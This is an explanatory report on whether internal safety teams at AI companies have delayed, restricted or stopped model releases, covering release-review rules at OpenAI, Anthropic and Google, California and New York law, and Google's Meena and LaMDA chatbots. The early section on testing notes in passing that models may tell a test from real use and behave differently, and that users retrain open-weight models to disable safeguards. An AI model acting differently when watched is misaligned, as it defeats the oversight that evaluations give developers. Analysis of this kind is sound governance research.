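# When Internal Safety Reviews Delayed or Changed AI Model Releases

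## What counts as a safety team changing a release, and how to check it

In a release review, an AI company's staff assess the risks of a new model before the company decides whether and how to launch it. These staff may belong to groups called responsible AI, ethics, preparedness or safety systems, and "safety team" here means any such group. AI companies commonly say these teams can hold a model back.

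It matters whether that is true, because few outside checks apply before a launch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no established mechanism for validating a developer's own judgement that a model's risks are acceptable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as summarised in ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), requires companies that sign it to make such a judgement before deployment, but the companies still make it themselves.

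A safety team's advertised authority is the power over releases that its company publicly says it has. This is easily confused with its actual authority, which is the power it has demonstrably used against a launch the company otherwise wanted. The two may differ a lot, a little or, in some companies, not at all, and only particular cases can show how much.

### From training to launch

Developers first collect a large amount of text, images or other data, then clean and filter it. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer and training it to refuse harmful requests. Engineers build the finished model into a product, often with filters that block dangerous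 questions or answers. After launch, the company monitors how people use the product and fixes problems.

Testing overlaps with much of a model's development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the document published with the models to report their tests, risks and safeguards, gives a recent example. Anthropic saved snapshots of the model at several points in training and kept a version without safeguards. It ran most of the tests in-house, but outside evaluators also tested different iterations, and their findings informed the launch decision.

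Some tests are fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers use to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra requirements under the company's own rules. In red-teaming, people or automated systems try to make the model misbehave, changing their approach as they learn what works. OpenAI has brought in outsiders for this since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Bengio and colleagues point out that a red team finding nothing does not show that the risk is low, especially if the team had little time or access. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, and may behave differently in each. Reviewers and product managers can therefore look at the same results and disagree in good faith about what to do.

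Reviewing a release and deciding whether to go ahead with it are separate steps, usually taken by different people. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, lets leadership approve or reject the reviewers' recommendations. Having a review step also does not guarantee that anyone exercised judgement during it. Some product managers interviewed for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), mostly at larger companies, assumed that colleagues elsewhere had already approved a product as responsible.

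A company's staff can use a model before its public launch, or without the company ever launching it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that outsiders know far less about how companies decide to use a model internally than about how they decide to release one.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

Most commercial models run on computers that the developer controls or rents. Users reach them through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can add a filter, close an account or switch the model off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run it on a private machine, alter it and pass it on.

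A hosting site can take down its copy, which deters casual users, but copies already downloaded still work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports more than 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Users have also retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The developer cannot monitor any of this centrally. It can look for indirect signs, such as abuse of a similar model that it hosts itself, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says these signs do not fully make up for the lack of central monitoring.

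*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that work done before release matters more when a model's weights are open. A reviewer who loses an argument about a hosted model before release may still win it afterward, when the first reports of misuse come in. Winning it that late is of little use with open weights, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

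### What a review can do to a release

A review that finds a problem can have several outcomes. The safeguards in the table are measures that limit harm from a model, such as trained refusals, misuse filters, monitoring and security controls.

| Outcome | What happens | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The company does not launch, and sets no new date | A proposal to launch, and the answer to it |
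| Delay | The company launches later than it had planned | The earlier date |
| Added conditions | The launch goes ahead with safeguards or limits that the plan lacked | The plan before and after the review |
| Restricted release | Only selected users get the model, or its riskiest abilities | A plan for wider access |
| Cancellation | The company abandons a model it had meant to launch | The launch plan, and the decision to drop it |
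| Withdrawal after launch | The company takes back a model or feature already in public use | The date of removal, and the reason given then |
| Override | Managers launch against the reviewers' recommendation | The recommendation itself |

The boundaries are not sharp. A refusal in January becomes a delay if the company launches in June. One model can also fall under two headings. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and gives direct access to Mythos only to users it has vetted. Staged release, in which a company publishes a model in steps (for example, starting with smaller versions or small groups of users), is harder to classify because it may be a concession to reviewers or an ordinary product rollout.

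Reviewers often have to bargain over the conditions they add to a release. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who work or recently worked on AI ethics at US technology companies. Several described negotiating which fixes a product needed before launch and which could wait for a later version. An outsider who sees only the launch cannot tell what the reviewers asked for and did not get. Overrides are even harder to detect, because the product looks the same whether the reviewers approved it, objected to it or never saw it.

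### Four questions for every case

To establish that a safety team changed a release, a case has to supply answers to four questions:

1. Was there a planned date, or a plan, that changed?
2. Did a safety finding cause the change?
3. Who made the decision?
4. Who says so?

Measuring a delay requires a planned release date. Six months of testing is not a delay if the company had always meant to test for six months. Likewise, a restricted release is not a change if the company never intended a wider one.

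Showing that a safety finding caused the change is harder. The finding must come before the decision it supposedly explains, but so do many other events. Companies also delay products because they do not work yet, there are too few chips to serve them, a lawyer has concerns, or a rival has just launched something better. The useful test is whether the company would have launched as planned if the reviewers had found nothing.

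The best evidence of whether a safety team changed a release is usually a document from the time, because its author did not yet know how events would turn out. A named participant can answer follow-up questions and has a reputation to lose, but also has a side to defend. Unnamed sources may know just as much, but readers have to trust the journalist's judgement of them. A company looking back has all the files, but also the strongest interest in how they are interpreted. A system card is useful because it can combine a near-contemporary record of the tests with the company's own account of why it acted on them.

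In a hypothetical case, a company's launch plan, dated 2 March, schedules its new model for 14 April. On 6 April the red team finds that the model will explain how to break into a hospital's network if the conversation is long enough. On 8 April the head of safety writes a memo recommending that the launch wait for a better filter. On 9 April a supplier reports that the servers for the model will not be ready until 1 May. On 10 April the chief executive moves the launch to 5 May without giving a reason in writing. The servers arrive on time, the filter passes its tests on 4 May, and the company releases the model on 5 May, announcing that it "took three extra weeks to get safety right". In August a former engineer tells a newspaper, on the record, that the real problem was the servers.

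The model launched 21 days after its planned date. For the first 17 of those days, the company had neither the servers nor the filter, and lacking either would have delayed the launch. The announcement and the engineer's account are therefore both correct but incomplete for that period. From 1 May the servers were ready and only the filter was missing, so safety alone explains only the last four days of the three weeks that the company publicly attributed to caution.

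Even those four days are little evidence yet of the safety team's power, because the chief executive made the decision. If the chief executive had wanted to launch on 1 May but gave way to the head of safety, the team exercised actual authority. If nobody at the company wanted to launch without the filter, the memo was sound advice that met no resistance. The memo is the best document in the case, but it proves only that the head of safety made a recommendation, not why the chief executive followed it.

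### Which cases become public

Real cases are rarely documented so completely. The public learns about them because someone had a reason to talk, and those reasons favor some accounts over others.

Companies publicise restraint more readily than bad news. Before launching its Astra model, for instance, OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, which described stronger safeguards and limits on access. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured a similar pattern. It followed 710 commitments through successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks, the published rules that link a model's dangerous abilities to the protections it must have. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of their revisions failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Language models did much of the coding and no second person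 coded the changes independently, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The study covers rules rather than launches, but a company that is quieter about weakening its rules has the same motive to be quiet about overriding its safety team.

Former employees probably skew the public record in the other direction, by disclosing more cases where a safety team was overruled than cases where it successfully vetoed a release. Someone who leaves after losing an argument over a launch has a grievance or a warning to make public, which someone who won does not, and has less to lose than the colleagues who stay. This is an inference from incentives, and Zhu's figures neither support nor contradict it.

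Vetoes can go unreported for a long time. A Google Cloud ethics committee voted in October 2020 against building a credit-scoring system for a client. The public learned of it eleven months later from Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), and only because ethics chiefs at Google, Microsoft and IBM had agreed to be interviewed. Changes made early in development leave even less evidence. If a safety researcher persuades colleagues to remove dangerous biology from the training data, the model may reach review without the worrying ability, so there is no delay or veto to report. Safety staff have trouble proving such successes even to their employers. People told Ahlawat and colleagues that it is hard to evaluate harms that an intervention averted.

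A tally of known cases therefore gives no rate. It cannot show how often reviewers object, or how often they prevail when they do.

### Why a chief executive's caution is not a safety team's power

If a chief executive reads a worrying test report and postpones a launch, the decision is made for safety reasons. But it does not show whether the launch would still have been postponed if only the safety team had been worried.

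The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. An overloaded executive who cannot check the reviewers' work may sign whatever they recommend, in which case the reviewers control the decision even though the executive has the formal right to make it. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) argues that formal authority exists only at the top, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Any authority below that is informal, and lasts as long as the boss finds it worthwhile to keep a promise not to overrule it.

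Nearly every large launch will have an executive's signature, so the signature doesn't show whether the safety team changed the release. The test is whether the executive gave way to the team. If the team stopped a launch that management wanted, that is evidence of the team's actual authority. If management already had doubts about the launch, stopping it is evidence of those doubts instead.

Visible clashes give only a lower bound on a safety team's power, because they miss its influence on product managers who expect a refusal and fix the problem beforehand. A team with real power may seldom have to use it. Ahlawat and colleagues found something similar at companies where ethics review had become a routine part of release. Product teams there knew the review was coming and had to think about harms in advance. Visible clashes are still the better test, because without them we can't distinguish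 a team that everyone obeys from one that never asks for anything product managers would resist.

A formal review procedure is weak evidence that a safety team changed a release. At one company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, a scientist on an ethics team was brought in to reduce the harms of a major product three months before it shipped. The scientist recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

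## Who can stop a release under company rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most detailed rules on who approves a release, and at both companies the chief executive takes part in the final decision. OpenAI's safety reviewers advise but cannot block a launch. At Anthropic, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer also takes part in the decision. The directors of both companies can intervene. Google and Microsoft have disclosed less about who approves their releases.

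### OpenAI's advisers and its board

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from several parts of the company. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair. Before a launch, the group receives a Capabilities Report with the results of tests for dangerous abilities. If the model has reached a capability threshold, the group also assesses a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and the remaining risk. It can then recommend the launch, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower release.

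The group decides some questions itself, such as whether the framework applies to a model in a doubtful case. But the chief executive makes the "go/no-go" decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The group also "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'" by withholding its advice, because OpenAI allows leadership to decide without it.

For major launches, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead, with any redactions it thinks necessary. It does not promise to publish the advisory group's recommendation, but employees can ask for a summary of it, so they could learn that the recommendation was overridden even if the public does not.

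OpenAI's board has had a Safety and Security Committee since May 2024 to oversee major model releases, according to OpenAI (2025). The committee can demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions. In September 2024, OpenAI said the committee could delay a launch until its safety concerns were met. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds allowed it. This is the strongest written power to stop a release at OpenAI, but the directors who hold it rely on employees to tell them when they might need to use it.

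Those employees' place in the company has been disputed. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and assigned the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson told TNW that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The two accounts disagree mainly about whether the new arrangement counts as disbanding the team.

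### Anthropic's officer and its Trust

At Anthropic, internal experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it should affect development and deployment. Under the version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the officer also approves relevant decisions about particular models, checks major contracts against the policy, and makes judgement calls where the policy is unclear.

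Anthropic has not written down what happens if the two disagree. Read literally, the policy requires both to approve, which would let the officer veto a launch. No other rule described here comes as close to giving an employee a veto. However, the policy does not protect the officer from dismissal or require the officer to come from a safety team. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Colleagues would find it hard to overrule Kaplan even without the title, so a refusal from Kaplan would be little evidence of the post's own power.

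After the chief executive and the officer have approved each Risk Report, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see it, along with the internal criticism. The Trust is a group of outside experts who own no shares in the company, and its main power is over who sits on the board. *Inside Anthropic* (Perrigo, 2024) reported that the Trust could elect and remove one of the five directors, and was due to have that power over three directors that November. A board can replace a chief executive, but that is a slow way to stop a launch.

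The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). Neither power is a routine vote on launches. Risk Reports follow their own calendar, so Anthropic can release a model between two of them. If that model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish an analysis of its risks, but the board and the Trust need not approve it.

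Anthropic redacts its published Risk Reports and must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees receive the full text. Anthropic must explain in the reports why a model's benefits justify its risks, but it does not have to disclose who inside the company disagreed. Staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, and the board hears about these complaints every quarter. This process would help reviewers whose managers had broken a rule, but not those whose managers had rejected their advice while following the rules.

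### Google's councils and the joint board with Microsoft

Google adopted its AI Principles in 2018, and a central group called Responsible Innovation reviewed projects against them. The hardest cases went to a council of senior executives. Google's cloud business had its own committee, which turned down a credit-scoring system in 2020. Google has published summaries of this work and a few examples, but not a record of its decisions. In early 2024 it broke up the Responsible Innovation group and moved most of its staff to the trust and safety department.

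Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president for responsibility Helen King have co-chaired. Co-founder Shane Legg has led a separate council on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Google's February 2025 safety framework named both councils and a trust and safety council as examples of bodies that would approve the company's response when a model neared a dangerous level of ability. The framework also barred general release of such a model until an "appropriate" governance body had found the case for its safety adequate.

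On paper, Google's councils make the decision, while OpenAI's group only advises. But Google did not specify which council would decide a given case, or whether the chief executive could overrule it. Senior managers chair the councils, so it is unclear whether the councils' approval is an independent check on management.

The Deployment Safety Board, made up of people from Microsoft and OpenAI, was meant to decide whether OpenAI could release its most capable models. Neither company controlled the board alone. The companies have not published its decisions or a full account of its rules, which is one reason people who were at OpenAI can still dispute which features of GPT-4 it approved.

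### How OpenAI's limits on release changed

OpenAI published its first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Much changed between the two versions, but the chief executive had the final say in both, and the advisory group had no veto in either.

| Rule | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Launching a model | The risk left after safeguards must be "medium" or lower | A model with "High" capability needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |
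| Developing it further | The risk left after safeguards must be "high" or lower | At "Critical" capability, development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Risk areas | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Reports to the board | Monthly by default | No set schedule |
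| Choosing the advisory group | Leadership, after consulting the board | Leadership |
| A rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, under conditions |

OpenAI's 2023 rules barred it from releasing a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. It could still launch a model with highly dangerous underlying abilities if the safeguards brought its score down enough. Fortune overstated the change when it reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" models.

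OpenAI changed how it judged the safeguards. Under the first version, evaluators ran the same tests on the model with and without its safeguards and graded each result. OpenAI later called that approach flawed, and there is a good case for dropping it, since a determined attacker may still get harmful answers from a model that passed a test by refusing to answer. The advisory group now weighs several kinds of evidence and decides whether the remaining risk is small enough. This is probably a better way to assess safeguards, but it weakens the position of a reviewer who opposes a launch, because an executive can dispute a colleague's view that the safeguards are insufficient more easily than a failing grade.

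The clause on rivals drew the sharpest criticism. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The AI critic Gary Marcus took the clause as a sign that none of OpenAI's safety promises were fixed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected instead that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular use), though he was glad that it had updated the framework.

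The clause is narrower than its critics implied. Before relying on it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has released such a model, judge that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. However, OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions, which is the clause's weak point.

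A less noticed passage may matter more in ordinary reviews. Whenever the advisory group assesses a model's safeguards, it considers the risk from comparable models that other companies have already released, and it can do so without a public announcement. A reviewer may therefore have to show that a launch would add to the existing danger, which is harder than showing that the model is dangerous.

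In 2025 OpenAI had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework again before it had one. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework but gave no date for a new version. If Astra turns out to be Critical, the update is late by OpenAI's own timetable. Most of the framework dated back to 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

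### Why Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, promising not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause, whatever other companies did.

Successive versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included an escape clause, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was on course to cause an imminent global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The May 2025 version also covered cases where a model needed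 stronger safeguards that were not ready. Anthropic would then act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels while those safeguards were being prepared, which might or might not mean delaying a launch.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment. It argued mainly that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, Anthropic said, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

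Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave further reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old policy implied that Anthropic would soon have to protect its models' weights against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that within about two years without pausing or nearly pausing development, potentially for years, and was not confident that a pause would persuade governments to act. In May 2025 Anthropic had introduced stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping novices build biological or chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stops work on such uncertain evidence may appear to be raising a false alarm.

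Williams and Freund explain that under Anthropic's old rules, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause. This gave the company an incentive not to make the finding. A strict rule can shift pressure from the executive who decides on the launch to the staff who interpret the tests.

Critics replied that the old commitment was useful because breaking it would have been embarrassing. Williams and Freund think that removing it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may copy the removal without adopting the new reporting duties. They wanted Anthropic to consider requiring board approval for models above a certain capability level. They still came to view the rewrite more favourably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. Chris Painter of METR,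 a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was more pessimistic. In remarks to TIME that appear in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Painter took the change as a sign that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

Karnofsky provides some of the best evidence for the critics, crediting the old policy with making busy departments cooperate on defences against jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without a very similar policy. The policy now relies partly on a public list of safety goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The goals don't give a safety team an agreed point at which a launch must wait, though they may motivate people just as well.

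Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. One is when it has a clear lead over every competitor and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all the competitors at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic's protections fall short of theirs. It may pause at any other time. Anthropic can change these promises if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose it and the board agrees. The board must consult the Trust but does not need its consent.

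### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns part of this voluntary system into law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine those that do not. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

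Neither law gives safety staff a veto. The company writes the framework and chooses who makes decisions under it, so complying need not change much. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian law and the European code of practice. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The document refers readers who want more detail on who makes deployment decisions to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that gives the chief executive the final say.

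The legal framework covers smaller disasters than the voluntary Preparedness Framework. It classes a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A reviewer can therefore invoke the legal framework against a launch whose risks fall below the Preparedness Framework's threshold.

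Whether a promise is legally enforceable may also depend on which document it appears in. Anthropic handles legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy in separate documents, so a promise made only in the policy may not be enforceable under either law. If a promise is in a company's legal framework, a reviewer can warn managers that breaking it may bring a fine as well as bad publicity. Managers who still want to launch can change the framework first. OpenAI's procedure is to present material changes to the board's safety committee "for oversight" and to publish them, with reasons, within 30 days.

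## Refusing a launch: Google's chatbots from Meena to Bard

Between 2020 and 2022, Google repeatedly declined to release chatbots that its own researchers wanted the public to use. In March 2023 it launched Bard, although two of its reviewers had reportedly recommended against it. The same AI Principles applied throughout, so the case allows a fairly direct comparison of what safety objections achieved when executives were wary of launching and when they were in a hurry.

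### The request to release Meena

Meena began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google-owned YouTube. Google Research presented it in January 2020. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. They asked paid raters whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% across the two questions, compared with 86% for people. The test did not cover safety or factual accuracy, so a high score was not evidence that the chatbot was fit to release.

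In its announcement of Meena, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), Google said it was not offering outsiders a demonstration because of the challenges of safety and bias. It was still considering whether to share the trained model with researchers in the following months. The announcement is the best document on Meena because Google published it almost three years before ChatGPT gave the company a reason to explain itself. However, it does not reveal who made the decision or whether anyone at Google disagreed.

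Evidence of a disagreement emerged only in March 2023, in a Wall Street Journal investigation that Fox Business republished as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, told the newspaper that the team had wanted to release Meena, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with its text generator GPT-2. According to Nemade, "Google leadership" rejected the proposal, saying Meena fell short of the AI Principles on safety and fairness.

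Nemade, who co-wrote the Meena paper and was willing to be named, is a good witness to the request. Three unnamed people with knowledge of the process told The New York Times that Google had considered Meena too risky to release. The Times's April 2023 report, which Communications Today reposted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, credits the Journal with the earlier story, and some of the same people may have spoken to both newspapers.

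Google did not dispute the refusal. A spokesman told the Journal that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that Google had barred it from wider release for "various reasons" over the years. This is consistent with Nemade's account but much vaguer, and the reasons may have included some unrelated to safety. Google has not published the team's proposal, the reviews or the reply. Google is not known to have abandoned a launch date, so this was a refusal of a request from researchers rather than a delay to a planned launch.

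### LaMDA and the departure of its developers

Noam Shazeer joined the project after the refusal. He had helped invent the Transformer, the type of model behind most modern chatbots. The team renamed the chatbot LaMDA and made it about 50 times larger. De Freitas and Shazeer pushed Google to give outside researchers access, to build LaMDA into Google Assistant, and later to offer a public demo. The Assistant team experimented with using LaMDA to answer questions, but executives would not approve the public demo.

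The Journal's unnamed sources said that executives turned the pair down several times, and at least once told them that the program did not meet company standards for safety and fairness. The sources did not explain the other refusals, so safety may not have been the reason for all of them.

In May 2021 Google chief executive Sundar Pichai presented LaMDA at the company's annual conference. He played two recorded conversations in which the chatbot spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. The recordings let Google promote the technology while controlling every word the public heard from it. Researchers had prepared them only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai.

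De Freitas and Shazeer then prepared to leave. Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but did not promise to release it, according to people briefed on the matter. The pair left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI. If Pichai had wanted to launch LaMDA, the prospect of losing two leading researchers would have given him a strong motive to overrule any reviewers who objected. Evidently he either was reluctant himself or did not think keeping the researchers was worth the risk of a release.

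### Blake Lemoine and the release that may have stopped in 2022

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who worked on AI ethics, tested LaMDA for bias in 2021. He told Futurism that this was part of a wider effort to determine whether the model was safe enough for products. Staff had drawn up a long list of concerns. Lemoine looked for biased answers and passed them to the developers, who could then change the data or retrain the model. In his account, the safety staff helped fix the product but had no vote on whether to launch it.

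Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, and Google fired the engineer in 2022 for disclosing conversations with it. Lemoine later told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference, but decided against it when Lemoine's conclusions began to cause controversy inside the company. In the Futurism interview, Lemoine instead said that Google had planned the release for autumn 2022 and cancelled it partly because of "some of the safety concerns I raised".

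If either version is right, this is the only known case in this history of one person's warning stopping a release. The evidence is poor because Lemoine is the only source, has an obvious interest in being believed, and gave two different dates, though Google may have dropped two separate plans. Google has said that his concerns lacked merit. According to PPC Land, it also presented a public version of LaMDA, an app called AI Test Kitchen, at the May 2022 conference, though Lemoine may have had a fuller release in mind.

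Even if Google cancelled a launch, that would not show that it had acted on a safety finding. It might have cancelled to avoid bad publicity, because an employee telling colleagues that the company's chatbot has feelings is embarrassing for Google whether or not the chatbot is dangerous.

### Reputation, advertising or an unfinished product

Nemade has given more than one account of Google's caution. Nemade told the Journal that leadership turned Meena down on grounds of safety and fairness. In TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, in December 2022, Nemade stressed Google's fear of damaging its reputation. Ten months later, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Nemade told Kantrowitz that the main obstacles were public relations and the memory of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users provoked it into supporting Hitler.

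These accounts are compatible, since a chatbot that praises Hitler is both unsafe and embarrassing. An executive might cite the AI Principles sincerely and still care most about bad press. But concern for safety and concern for reputation lead to different decisions once another company has released a chatbot and taken the first criticism, because releasing one is then less embarrassing even though its false or abusive answers are as harmful as before.

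At a staff meeting in December 2022, Pichai and Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said that the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT because of ‘risk’*.

A second explanation is that a chatbot threatened Google's main source of income. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022, mostly from search advertising. Google makes money when people click on ads beside search results, and TheWrap argued that ads fit awkwardly into a conversation. The Journal's sources said executives worried about how public demos would affect this business and Google's reputation.

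Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who worked at Google during this period, described both worries in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*. He recalled that perhaps half the people at Google were sceptics, who expected LaMDA to remain unsafe, keep inventing facts and undermine search. His account is not neutral, because he wanted to launch LaMDA and now runs AI at Microsoft, a competitor. Advertising was probably a consideration, but none of these witnesses describes an executive refusing a particular request because of it.

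Google says it held LaMDA back because it was not good enough. A spokesman told the Journal that there was a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product that people could safely use every day. Pichai made a similar argument in April 2026, saying that the internal version was "a lot more toxic" and that Google perhaps had a higher bar for quality than others.

The technical record partly supports this. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) based their safety test on the AI Principles. People chatted with the model, sometimes trying to provoke it, and three raters checked each reply against a list of possible harms. A reply passed if at least two raters found no violation for each harm. The researchers also trained LaMDA to predict these ratings so that it could discard its worst replies before users saw them. This helped considerably, but the model still performed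 far below people on safety. Known sources supported 73.2% of its claims about the world. De Freitas and Shazeer, who wanted to release LaMDA, both co-wrote the paper.

Quality and safety overlap here, because a confident false answer about a medicine is a failure of both. Poor quality is a good reason to keep LaMDA out of Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month, but it does not explain every refusal. Outside researchers expect prototypes to fail and could have helped find the faults, so poor quality is a much weaker reason to deny them access.

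In an interview uploaded to YouTube in January 2023, Shazeer said the project caused "a bit of a stir" at Google, and that the pair eventually decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". This fits the idea that Google had more to lose than a new company did, but he did not say whether the risk was to its reputation, its revenue or its users' safety.

Fear of reputational damage is the best-supported explanation, because both Nemade and Google's leaders described it. But the safety concern may also have been sincere. Fortune (2023) reported that in November 2022 Zoubin Ghahramani, Google's vice president of research, told the Associated Press that it would not yet be responsible for Google to let people mass-produce AI content without controls. He said this four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, so he was not explaining away a rival's success.

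### Whether reviewers or executives made the decision

None of these accounts shows a review team refusing to release Meena or LaMDA. Nemade named "Google leadership", and the Journal's other sources referred to executives. The Times's three sources did not identify who had judged Meena too risky. Only the spokesman's remark about "many reviews" indicates that reviewers took part.

Nobody has described a finding about the chatbots that executives simply accepted, or an executive who wanted to launch and gave way to one. There is no known equivalent of the Google Cloud committee's vote against the credit-scoring system. Reviewers could still have had real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, if executives did accept their findings.

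The review process also had gaps. In April 2023, Bloomberg's Julia Love and Davey Alba reported that ethics reviews of products and features were almost entirely voluntary, according to two employees (*Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, Insurance Journal, 2023). The exceptions were research papers, Google Cloud's deals and products, and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. Because product managers could often choose not to consult the review team, it was not in a strong position to block a launch by itself.

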